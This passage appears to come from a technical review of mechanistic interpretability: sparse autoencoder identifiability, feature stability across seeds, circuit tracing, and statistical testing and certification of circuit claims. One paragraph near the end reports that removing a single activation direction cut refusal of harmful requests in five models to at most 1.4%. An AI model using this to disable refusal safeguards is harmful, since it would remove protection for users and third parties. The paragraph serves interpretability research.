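Some theorems guarantee a unique dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is exactly Az, where A contains the directions of M true features and z contains their activation levels. Their uniqueness theorem needs three further conditions.

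| Condition | Meaning | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | No input uses more than K features | Unknown, since nobody knows the true features |
| Separability | No mixture of up to 2K features nearly cancels out | Likely for random directions in enough dimensions, but unknown for real features |
| Richness | Every set of K features occurs together, in varied proportions | Not where features imply or exclude each other |

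The limit is 2K because two descriptions with K features each can differ in up to 2K features. If no such difference cancels out, different descriptions always give different activations. Under these conditions, no other separable dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K features for some inputs.

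The coloured shapes show why richness matters. Each shape has only one colour, so "blue" and "red" never occur together, and the theorem cannot rule out a dictionary of nine combinations. In the extreme case, where two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove that a dictionary with m units, fewer than M, will approximately recover any feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. This requires a suitable sparsity setting, a loss close enough to the minimum, and data in which, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

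The guarantee covers few features. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of the number of SAE units. Ignoring the unknown constant, an SAE with 4,096 units is guaranteed to recover 64 features. Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations and think a stronger theorem is possible. They also prove a version for general and specific features that occur together, which predicts that a large enough SAE will recover both.

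The theory predicts that common features in a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In SAEs with 4,096 units, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 units. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main directions of variation, at most 15% of directions were shared.

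These results are hard to reconcile with the view that SAE features are arbitrary. But the embeddings have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so a dictionary of 4,096 directions is at most a third larger than the space. Paulo and Belrose found that small dictionaries are more reproducible than large ones. Text embeddings may also differ from the activations inside a model that generates text. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that the true features exist.

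Part of the conflict with Leask and colleagues may come from the number of active units. Their GPT-2 SAEs averaged between 35 and 44 active units at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. In their experiments, a feature for words starting with "a" became harder to find as the SAE grew, then easier again. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active units. But Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found that TopK SAEs with more active units share fewer features across seeds. Allowing more active units, which reduces splitting, may therefore make features less reproducible.

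Ghosh and colleagues give conditions under which an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. Both SAEs must be trained successfully on enough data with the same objective, and the best solutions must all contain the same features. The last condition is identifiability, so the theorem assumes the property in dispute, and no one has shown that language-model activations have it.

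### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a goal and measure it routinely. Their measure pairs the features of two SAEs one to one and averages the cosine similarities. They reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations, which suggests that low agreement is avoidable.

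However, an average of 0.80 can come from very different distributions. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, or half could have 1.0 and half 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.7, all features would count as shared in the first case but only half in the second. Reporting the whole distribution would avoid this ambiguity.

Consistency is a useful check because it can fail even when description scores look good. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply, although many features still had high-scoring descriptions. But a consistent feature can still be wrong, because absorption lowers the loss and so could appear in the same place in every run.

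The method can also create consistency by itself. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialized every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same random seed. They suggest that this probably helped another team match features between layers. If two SAEs start with the same directions and those directions change little during training, their features will match even if the SAEs have learned very little.

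Several training methods aim to make runs with different seeds learn similar features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Fel and colleagues (2025), who tie each direction to typical examples in the data, and Sophie Wang and colleagues (2025), who impose an order on the features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features. However, this method requires training several SAEs to produce one. The further training also made some features less stable again, which suggests that less stable directions can help with reconstruction.

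### Subspaces that recur when features do not

In the circle example, none of the three directions match between the two SAEs, but both sets lie in the same plane. This suggests that a weaker claim, about the plane rather than the individual directions, may hold across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 that shared a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run. The SAEs also found the region containing the other 20, but those features recurred only about 25% of the time.

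Similarly, in GPT-2, the main directions of variation among the unstable features in one run accounted for much of the variation among those in other runs. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the unstable features effectively spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of a random direction on average. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run provides stronger evidence. It worked almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score of around 0.7, whereas calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2.

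Unstable features therefore seem to come from a region of the activation space that belongs to the model, while the directions within it vary with the seed. A researcher could still ablate the whole region and measure the effect, but a label for one direction in it would describe a single training run. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Replacement models

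An SAE describes activations at one point in a network. A transcoder, a related tool, learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active units, so it can stand in for the MLP. Leask and colleagues cite Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), who used transcoders to simplify the analysis of a GPT-2 circuit that compares numbers.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLPs with transcoders whose units can each contribute to several later layers. With the largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which is too few to treat it as a general substitute.

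To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. If the MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder 7, the error term is 3. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but this isn't evidence that the graph is correct, because a transcoder that always output 0 would also match, with an error term of 10.

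The graph shows how features influence one another and the output, but it doesn't explain what produces the error terms, so any computation inside them stays hidden. Ameisen and colleagues report how much of the influence on the output passes through features rather than errors. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

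The main test of a graph is to change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a step for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

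The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, because the graph could have predicted the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence for the particular features in the graph. Transcoders are also trained to be sparse, which can lead them to split or absorb features, so a transcoder with another seed or size might divide "Texas" into different features and pass the same test. Repeating the analysis with a second transcoder would show which parts of the graph depend on the first transcoder.

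## Sampling error, repeated testing and unstable circuits

A different random seed can give a different transcoder, and so a different graph. The result of an interpretability study can also change with the researcher's sample of prompts, search method and threshold for what to include. The resulting circuit or list of features is therefore an estimate, and readers need to know how much it might change if someone repeated the work.

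### From prompts to a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, set out what a circuit search estimates. Let S(e, x, x′) be the change in output when connection e takes its activation from a corrupted prompt x′ during a run on prompt x. The researcher wants the average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind, but can only average over the n prompts in the sample:

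target: μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

estimate: μ̂ₑ = (1/n) Σ S(e, xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

A selection rule, such as a cut-off, then turns the estimates into a circuit, and a small error in an estimate can change which connections the circuit includes. Suppose two connections have average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. If the two effects vary independently, the weaker connection will have the higher estimate in about 24% of samples, and a circuit with room for only one of them will then include the weaker one.

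Méloux and colleagues found a standard deviation across prompts of roughly half the mean when they measured effects exactly in GPT-2 Small. Most searches use a faster approximation called edge attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient of the output measure. With this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A single prompt is therefore a poor guide, but if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to about 3% of the mean. More prompts will not correct any systematic error in the approximation.

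A threshold can make a circuit look unstable even without sampling error. He et al. followed a language model through training and recorded the smallest set of heads that could transfer an answer with over 95% success. In the second half of training, the size of this set went from two to three and back, while the model's accuracy on the task stayed about the same. The size changed because a small change in success rate moved the best pair of heads across the 95% threshold.

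### Testing thousands of features

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 SAE features for a link with legal text and counts any result with p below 0.05 as a finding. If none of the features is linked to legal text, the expected number of findings is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. The researcher could probably write plausible labels for some of the ten strongest. The dead-salmon study demonstrated the same problem in brain scans.

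A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value of 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005 or less. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. The correction can take a lot of computation, because a researcher who gets p-values by randomly shuffling the labels needs at least 199,999 shuffles to reach that threshold.

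Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k / m, and reports the first k features. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features really relate to legal text, and each has a p-value below 0.0001.

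| Rule | Cut-off for p | Expected false positives | Real features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 495 | 100 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | About 0.0005 | About 5 | 100 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | 0.05 | Only those with p below 0.000005 |

Without a correction, 83% of the findings would be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. SAE features can compete to represent the same thing, so the tests may not meet this assumption. A version of the procedure that allows any dependence divides the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 tests.

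Either correction works only if m includes every test the researcher ran. Someone who searched twelve layers and reports one has run 120,000 tests.

### Circuits from resampled and reworded prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits vary by drawing 100 samples, with replacement, from an existing set of prompts, so that some prompts appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. They then reran the full circuit search on each sample. This procedure, called the bootstrap, imitates drawing different prompts in the first place. They also tried newly generated datasets and reworded prompts.

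They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The tasks were the Mary and John task, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
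|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
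| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The perfect agreement score in GPT-2 Small is less impressive than it looks, because that circuit has only one connection. The low scores for the Mary and John task in Llama-3.2-1B are also hard to interpret. The bootstrap circuits there were poor explanations as well as unstable, disagreeing with the full model on 66% of prompts, so their instability doesn't tell us much about circuits that work. GPT-2 Small is a fairer case because its circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their overlap was still just 0.67.

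The bootstrap also gave much lower overlap than new datasets, which is odd because the two should give similar results if the datasets are the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from new datasets disagreed with the model on 15% of prompts, compared with 66% for the bootstrap circuits, so something else about the two experiments probably differed. Méloux and colleagues instead suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual connections are to sampling noise.

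Changing the search settings had a larger effect. The researchers ran seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median one. On the Mary and John task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one (1/14). But five of the seven circuits, including the one with the lowest overlap, disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. On the greater-than task, where most of the circuits disagreed on only about 20%, the overlap still fell to 0.086.

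However, the circuits are far from random. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared. A few appeared in most of the circuits, and one appeared in 91.5% of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that counting all connections equally could hide a stable core.

They recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In the table, only the one-connection circuit meets this threshold. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for overlap that arises by chance. If two random circuits each contain a fraction f of the available components, their expected overlap is roughly f / (2 − f). That is 0.05 when f is 10% but 0.82 when f is 90%, so two large random circuits could meet the threshold.

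### Ties and random baselines

Random circuits have come close to an overlap of 0.8. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. When they extracted a circuit from the same model twice, the overlap was 0.78–0.80. In the model where they held 75% of the weights at zero, random circuits of the same size reached 0.75–0.77.

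They mainly compared that sparse model with an ordinary one. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit and, separately, the ten highest-scoring groups of connections.

| What they compared | Correct predictions | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
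| Random groups, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The overlap of 0.666 partly reflects how the software broke ties, so it doesn't establish that the models use much the same circuit. Two lists of ten heads would have this overlap if they shared eight. But many heads had equal scores, and the software filled the remaining places in order of head number, so it chose the same low-numbered heads in both models. If 40 heads tied for all ten places, choosing by number would give identical lists and an overlap of 1, while choosing at random would give about 2.5 shared heads and an overlap of about 0.14.

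The overlap between groups of connections did not differ significantly from the random baseline (p = 0.32 and 0.39). Each column has only 16 matched cases, so this is weak evidence that the two models share nothing. A separate analysis that scored individual weights and had no ties at the cut-off gave a head overlap of 0.006, compared with 0.005 for random heads.

Sheng and Fu's ranking of three training conditions by circuit size was more stable. It stayed the same when they repeated the extraction and when they changed how they represented attention heads. A claim about circuit size can therefore hold up even if a claim about which heads are in the circuit does not. The study covers one artificial task, so we can't infer from it how many published overlap figures depend on ties, but researchers can easily report their tie-breaking rule and try others.

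### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Overlap shows whether a search gives the same circuit twice. Whether a particular circuit meets a stated standard is a separate matter, for which Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed five tests. They applied them to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models:

- the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small;
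- a greater-than circuit in the same model;
- an induction circuit in a two-layer model, which continues a repeated sequence (for example, completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley");
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code.

They also ran the three strictest tests on two circuits compiled from known programs, which passed all three.

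| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the data | Found circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Do not reject it | None |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Do not reject it | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing a random extra one, over 90% of the time | Do not reject it for any connection | Induction, possibly docstring |
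| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time | Reject it | All four, for some sizes of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Reject it | All four against circuits from the rest of the model; all but docstring against circuits from the whole model |

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the full model. The share was 24% for the Mary and John circuit, 10% for docstring, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scored slightly lower than the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

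**Independence.** They removed the circuit and measured how strongly the scores of the rest of the model depended on the full model's scores. Then they shuffled one set of scores among the prompts many times and counted how often the shuffled data showed a stronger dependence. The shuffled dependence was stronger 67% of the time for the induction circuit, so they found no sign that the rest of the model carried information about the task. For the other three circuits, it was stronger 1% of the time or less.

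The minimality test added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the added connections and recorded the change in score. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times gave a reference distribution of score changes for connections assumed to do nothing useful. The test then compared every real connection with this distribution, using a Bonferroni correction. About 20% of the connections in the Mary and John circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The docstring circuit passes in the paper's main results, but according to an appendix fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the random ones.

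For these three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes more easily when the sample is small. If a circuit outscores the model on 2 of 10 prompts, the equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.18 and the circuit passes. If it outscores the model on 20 of 100 prompts, the same proportion, the p-value is far below 0.001 and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault, so a pass on either is hard to interpret without the sample size.

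In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit fails. Each test used 100 random circuits, and a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% level, that it would beat more than 90% of all such random circuits. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. The other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30% as many connections as the model.

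For the two GPT-2 circuits, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit when the researchers replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit. All five results are for a fixed set-up, including the ablation method, and can change with a different one.

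### Looking at the results and continuing

A standard test also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. But people often look at the score after 100 prompts, run more if the result is unclear, and stop when it looks convincing. Each look is another chance to mistake noise for a real effect, and an ordinary 95% interval accounts for only one look.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a tool called a confidence sequence to interpretability experiments. This is a series of intervals, one after each prompt, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop at any point. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest versions have these half-widths:

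one look: √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

any number of looks: √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The values of δₙ add up to δ, so the second formula spreads a 5% chance of error over every possible stopping point. With 2,000 prompts, the half-width is 0.030 if researchers look at the results once and 0.070 if they look any number of times.

A betting method gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little. To test whether the true average could be as low as 0.90, a bettor starts with $1 and bets that scores will be higher. After each score Y, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − 0.90), where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is 0.90 or lower, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If every score is 0.97 and λ is 0.5, the money grows by 3.5% per prompt and passes $20 after 88 prompts.

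Asiaee tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the Mary and John task. Restoring them in a corrupted run recovered an average of 96–97% of the logit difference. The betting method needed 102 to 118 prompts to establish that recovery was at least 90%. The simpler method needed almost 2,000 for the three largest circuits and had still not established this for the other two by that point.

The guarantee holds only if the score has fixed limits, the prompts are independent draws from a stated distribution, and the researcher states how the interventions are chosen. A researcher who tests K circuits and reports the best needs a correction, such as using δ/K for each. Researchers may concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they pick each one before seeing its score and weight the results to match the original distribution. In Asiaee's experiments this saved few samples,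 and sometimes it required more. A sampler that learned from past failures took a median of 3,800 samples to confirm a fidelity of 0.90, compared with 1,217 for plain random sampling.

The guarantee doesn't show that recovery is the right thing to measure. The three-head circuit consists of name movers, which copy the answer to the output. Their activations from the clean run already contain the right name, so restoring them brings back the answer without showing how the model found it. The score also caps recovery at 100%, so a circuit that overshoots, as the Mary and John circuit did in some of Miller and colleagues' tests, would get a perfect score and a very narrow interval.

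The choice of interventions can matter more than the width of the interval. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of 512 hidden units and checked whether the reduced network gave the same answers as the original after swapping activations between images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure is correct as a claim about agreement at its own swap rate.

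### What a finite experiment can certify

He and colleagues apply similar methods to claims about the size of a circuit, such as "some set of at most three heads is enough". Researchers usually check such a claim by measuring the success rate of many sets of heads on a batch of prompts and seeing whether any exceeds the threshold. The highest of many estimates tends to be too high by chance. When the true success rate of the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method wrongly accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

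Their alternative keeps a running measure of evidence for each set, like the money in the betting example, and averages it over all the sets. If the claim is false, the average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With 1,000 candidate sets, a single good set has to reach about 20,000 to bring the average to 20. Because evidence grows exponentially, this takes only about 3.3 times as many prompts as reaching 20. In 3,600 trials on language models where the claim was false by half a point, the method never accepted it.

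The number of trials needed depends mainly on how close the success rate is to the threshold. By the lower bound ln(1/α) / D*, showing that a set's success rate exceeds 90% takes an average of at least about 290 trials if the true rate is 94%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. In practice, the method took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

The researchers then tested seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the candidate heads and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions per claim. They had expected 80% of the intervention counts to fall within the predicted ranges, and 89% did. The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, so it would allow about 11 errors if all 223 claims were false. Every certified set of heads also exceeded its threshold on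 a fresh sample of prompts.

Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Testing each head in a model on its own took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed three.

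These certificates assume independent prompts from a stated source, a fixed threshold and a fixed way of intervening. Evidence for a set counts only if it is collected after the search proposes that set, so the prompts that suggested a set cannot also confirm it. "Three heads" means three heads that can transfer an answer when patched at the last word, and the result does not cover the earlier steps that produce the answer.

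The same limit applies to a result about refusal, which matters more in practice. In five models that refuse most harmful requests, He and colleagues certified, with 120 to 200 trials per model, that removing one direction from the activations stops more than 90% of refusals. On 572 harmful requests, refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents harm, a decision to refuse, or some steady signal that refusal needs, like the one Yavuz found in the neurons for capital cities.

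## Predictions that can fail and tests with known answers

The claim about refusal by He and colleagues was precise enough to be proved wrong, because it required that removing one direction stop more than 90% of refusals. Many interpretability claims set no such threshold. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied so heavily on intuition that some of its progress was illusory. They blamed a lack of falsifiable hypotheses, the appeal of striking pictures, unchecked methods, too little measurement and too few experiments with human users.

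One of their examples is a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A program that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice. They also discuss saliency maps, which did not help people predict a network's answers in one experiment and helped only slightly in another.

Their other case study concerns neurons that respond to one class of image. Ablating such a neuron shows what happens to a network that learned to rely on it, but not whether a network could have learned the task equally well without such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in earlier work by penalising this selectivity during training. The networks largely did not need it, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance.

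As a remedy, they show how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | They could exist by chance or go unused |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | It names no rival |
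| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on mixtures of neurons, ablating a mixed direction should do more damage | It gives no numbers |

The last column is partly a criticism of Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version. They write that this version separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments are ablations, and they say elsewhere that ablating single neurons cannot test sufficiency. Backup components could also break the proportional relation even if the network normally uses the neurons.

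### From "this head copies names" to a test

The claim that head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small copies names has the same weakness as the vaguer hypotheses in the table. It does not say how often the head copies, on which sentences, or what else the head might be doing. A falsifiable version could look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 new sentences of the Mary and John type, with names that played no part in finding the circuit |
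| Intervention | Make the head attend only to "Mary", then only to "John", and hold all later components fixed |
| Predicted effect | Each time, the head's direct contribution favours the attended name by at least 1 logit in at least 90% of sentences |
| Rival account | The head outputs the name that occurs once, whichever name it attends to |
| Refuting result | The share is below 90% for either name |

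Both accounts predict that the head will favour "Mary" when it attends to "Mary". Their predictions differ when it attends to "John", so only that half of the experiment can distinguish them. A further test could make the head attend to "store". If it copied that word equally well, the original claim would be true but too narrow, since the head would copy words in general.

As with random baselines, passing a test is strong evidence for an account only if the rival account makes passing unlikely. Forcing the head's attention would probably change the output under both accounts, so the vaguer prediction that the output will change could not favour either. *Evaluating Explanations* calls an explanation precise if its predictions are concentrated on a small part of what could happen, and treats precision as a virtue in itself.

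Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form, and a neuron that appears to cause this choice. In their imagined training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so the neuron could be responding to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to a man, which would not. Repeating the original experiment could not show which explanation is right, however consistent the results. Testing a sentence about a male teacher could, because the neuron should be inactive if it responds to doctors and active if it responds to men.

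### When a prediction fails

An experiment tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the method. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and P is the prediction, the reasoning is

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies P

If P is false, at least one item on the left is false, but logic does not determine which. If head 9.9 failed the copying test, a defender could say that forcing its attention produced unnatural activations or that the new names were too rare for the model to handle.

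Either excuse might be right, so it helps to state the assumptions beforehand and give each its own check. The researcher could require that the head's output stay within the range seen on ordinary sentences, and that the full model get at least 95% of the new sentences right. A second head already known to copy words could serve as a control. If the control also fails, the experiment is probably faulty. If the control and the other checks pass but head 9.9 fails, the most likely explanation is that the copying claim is wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes recording such dependencies publicly, so that anyone can trace a claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims that support it.

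Sometimes a researcher instead rescues the hypothesis by adding an exception, such as "the head copies names, except after a comma". *Evaluating Explanations* borrows a test for such additions from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that good explanations are hard to vary. The paper scores an explanation E by

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score. Suppose an exception makes the explanation 10 bits longer and the observed data 2⁵ = 32 times as probable. With logarithms to base 2, the score changes by 5 − 10 = −5, so the exception is not worth its added complexity. If it made the data 2¹⁵ times as probable, the score would rise by 5. The result depends on how one measures complexity, a problem that testing the exception on new sentences avoids.

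### Thresholds set in advance

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The model reads sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position it outputs the current bracket, the number of brackets still open and whether the sequence is valid so far. McCann also trained four more models from different random starting weights, but with the same input and output weights, and compared them with the main one.

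| What the test measures | Threshold | Main model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three below, one at 0.00019 |
| Largest squared difference in weights, after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| The same for effects of ablation on the loss | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

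The main model therefore narrowly missed the first threshold and passed the other three. McCann points out that those three passes are trivial. The weights matched perfectly because the description of the algorithm was a tidied copy of the model with labels added. The two correlations were high because McCann changed the prediction method.

The original plan was to predict each component's effect from a gradient, which approximates the effect of a large change from that of a very small one. Across five models, the correlations with the measured effects were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. McCann blamed an auxiliary assumption, arguing that gradients in a fully trained model are too small and noisy for this purpose, and switched to integrated gradients. This method adds up the gradients along the path from the average activation m to the actual activation a:

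∫₀¹ ∇f(m + t(a − m)) · (a − m) dt = f(a) − f(m)

Apart from its sign, the right-hand side is the effect of replacing a with m, which is what the experiment measures. The diagnosis may well be correct, since the gradient method also failed on a Pythia model, with a correlation of 0.05. But the replacement formula turned a prediction that could fail into an identity that holds whatever algorithm the network uses.

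A model could fail the first threshold, but on the main model this threshold compares the outputs with the correct answers, so an accurate model would pass regardless of how it worked inside. Therefore, none of the four tests on the main model could have falsified the proposed mechanism.

The comparisons with the other models were real tests, and most of them failed. The last two rows count as one failure because both used the same measurement. McCann reports all this openly, but calls a change to the training penalty the "one deviation" from the plan. McCann also changed the prediction method, replaced the planned description of the algorithm and used a tenth of the planned test samples.

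The failures led McCann to hypothesize that models trained from different random starts compute the same function in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations very badly, but after a fitted rotation it reached an explained variance of 0.976 to 0.990. In the paper's own baseline, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so much of the recovery could come from matching the overall shape of the activations rather than individual features. In nine Pythia models, the activity of matched SAE units had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation, up from nearly 0. The rotation accounts for some of the difference between models, but the evidence that it accounts for most of the difference is weaker than the reconstruction scores suggest.

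Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it on models that were not used to form it. They then run interventions with controls and check whether larger changes have larger effects. Finally, they test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

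Bugaud applied the procedure to small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The claim was about dimensions of that state that do not vary with the input. On 300 new models, the prediction had a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 92.0%. Altering the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale. If the 393 trials were independent, the true rate at which the alteration breaks the behaviour is at least 99.2% (0.05^(1/393)), with 95% confidence.

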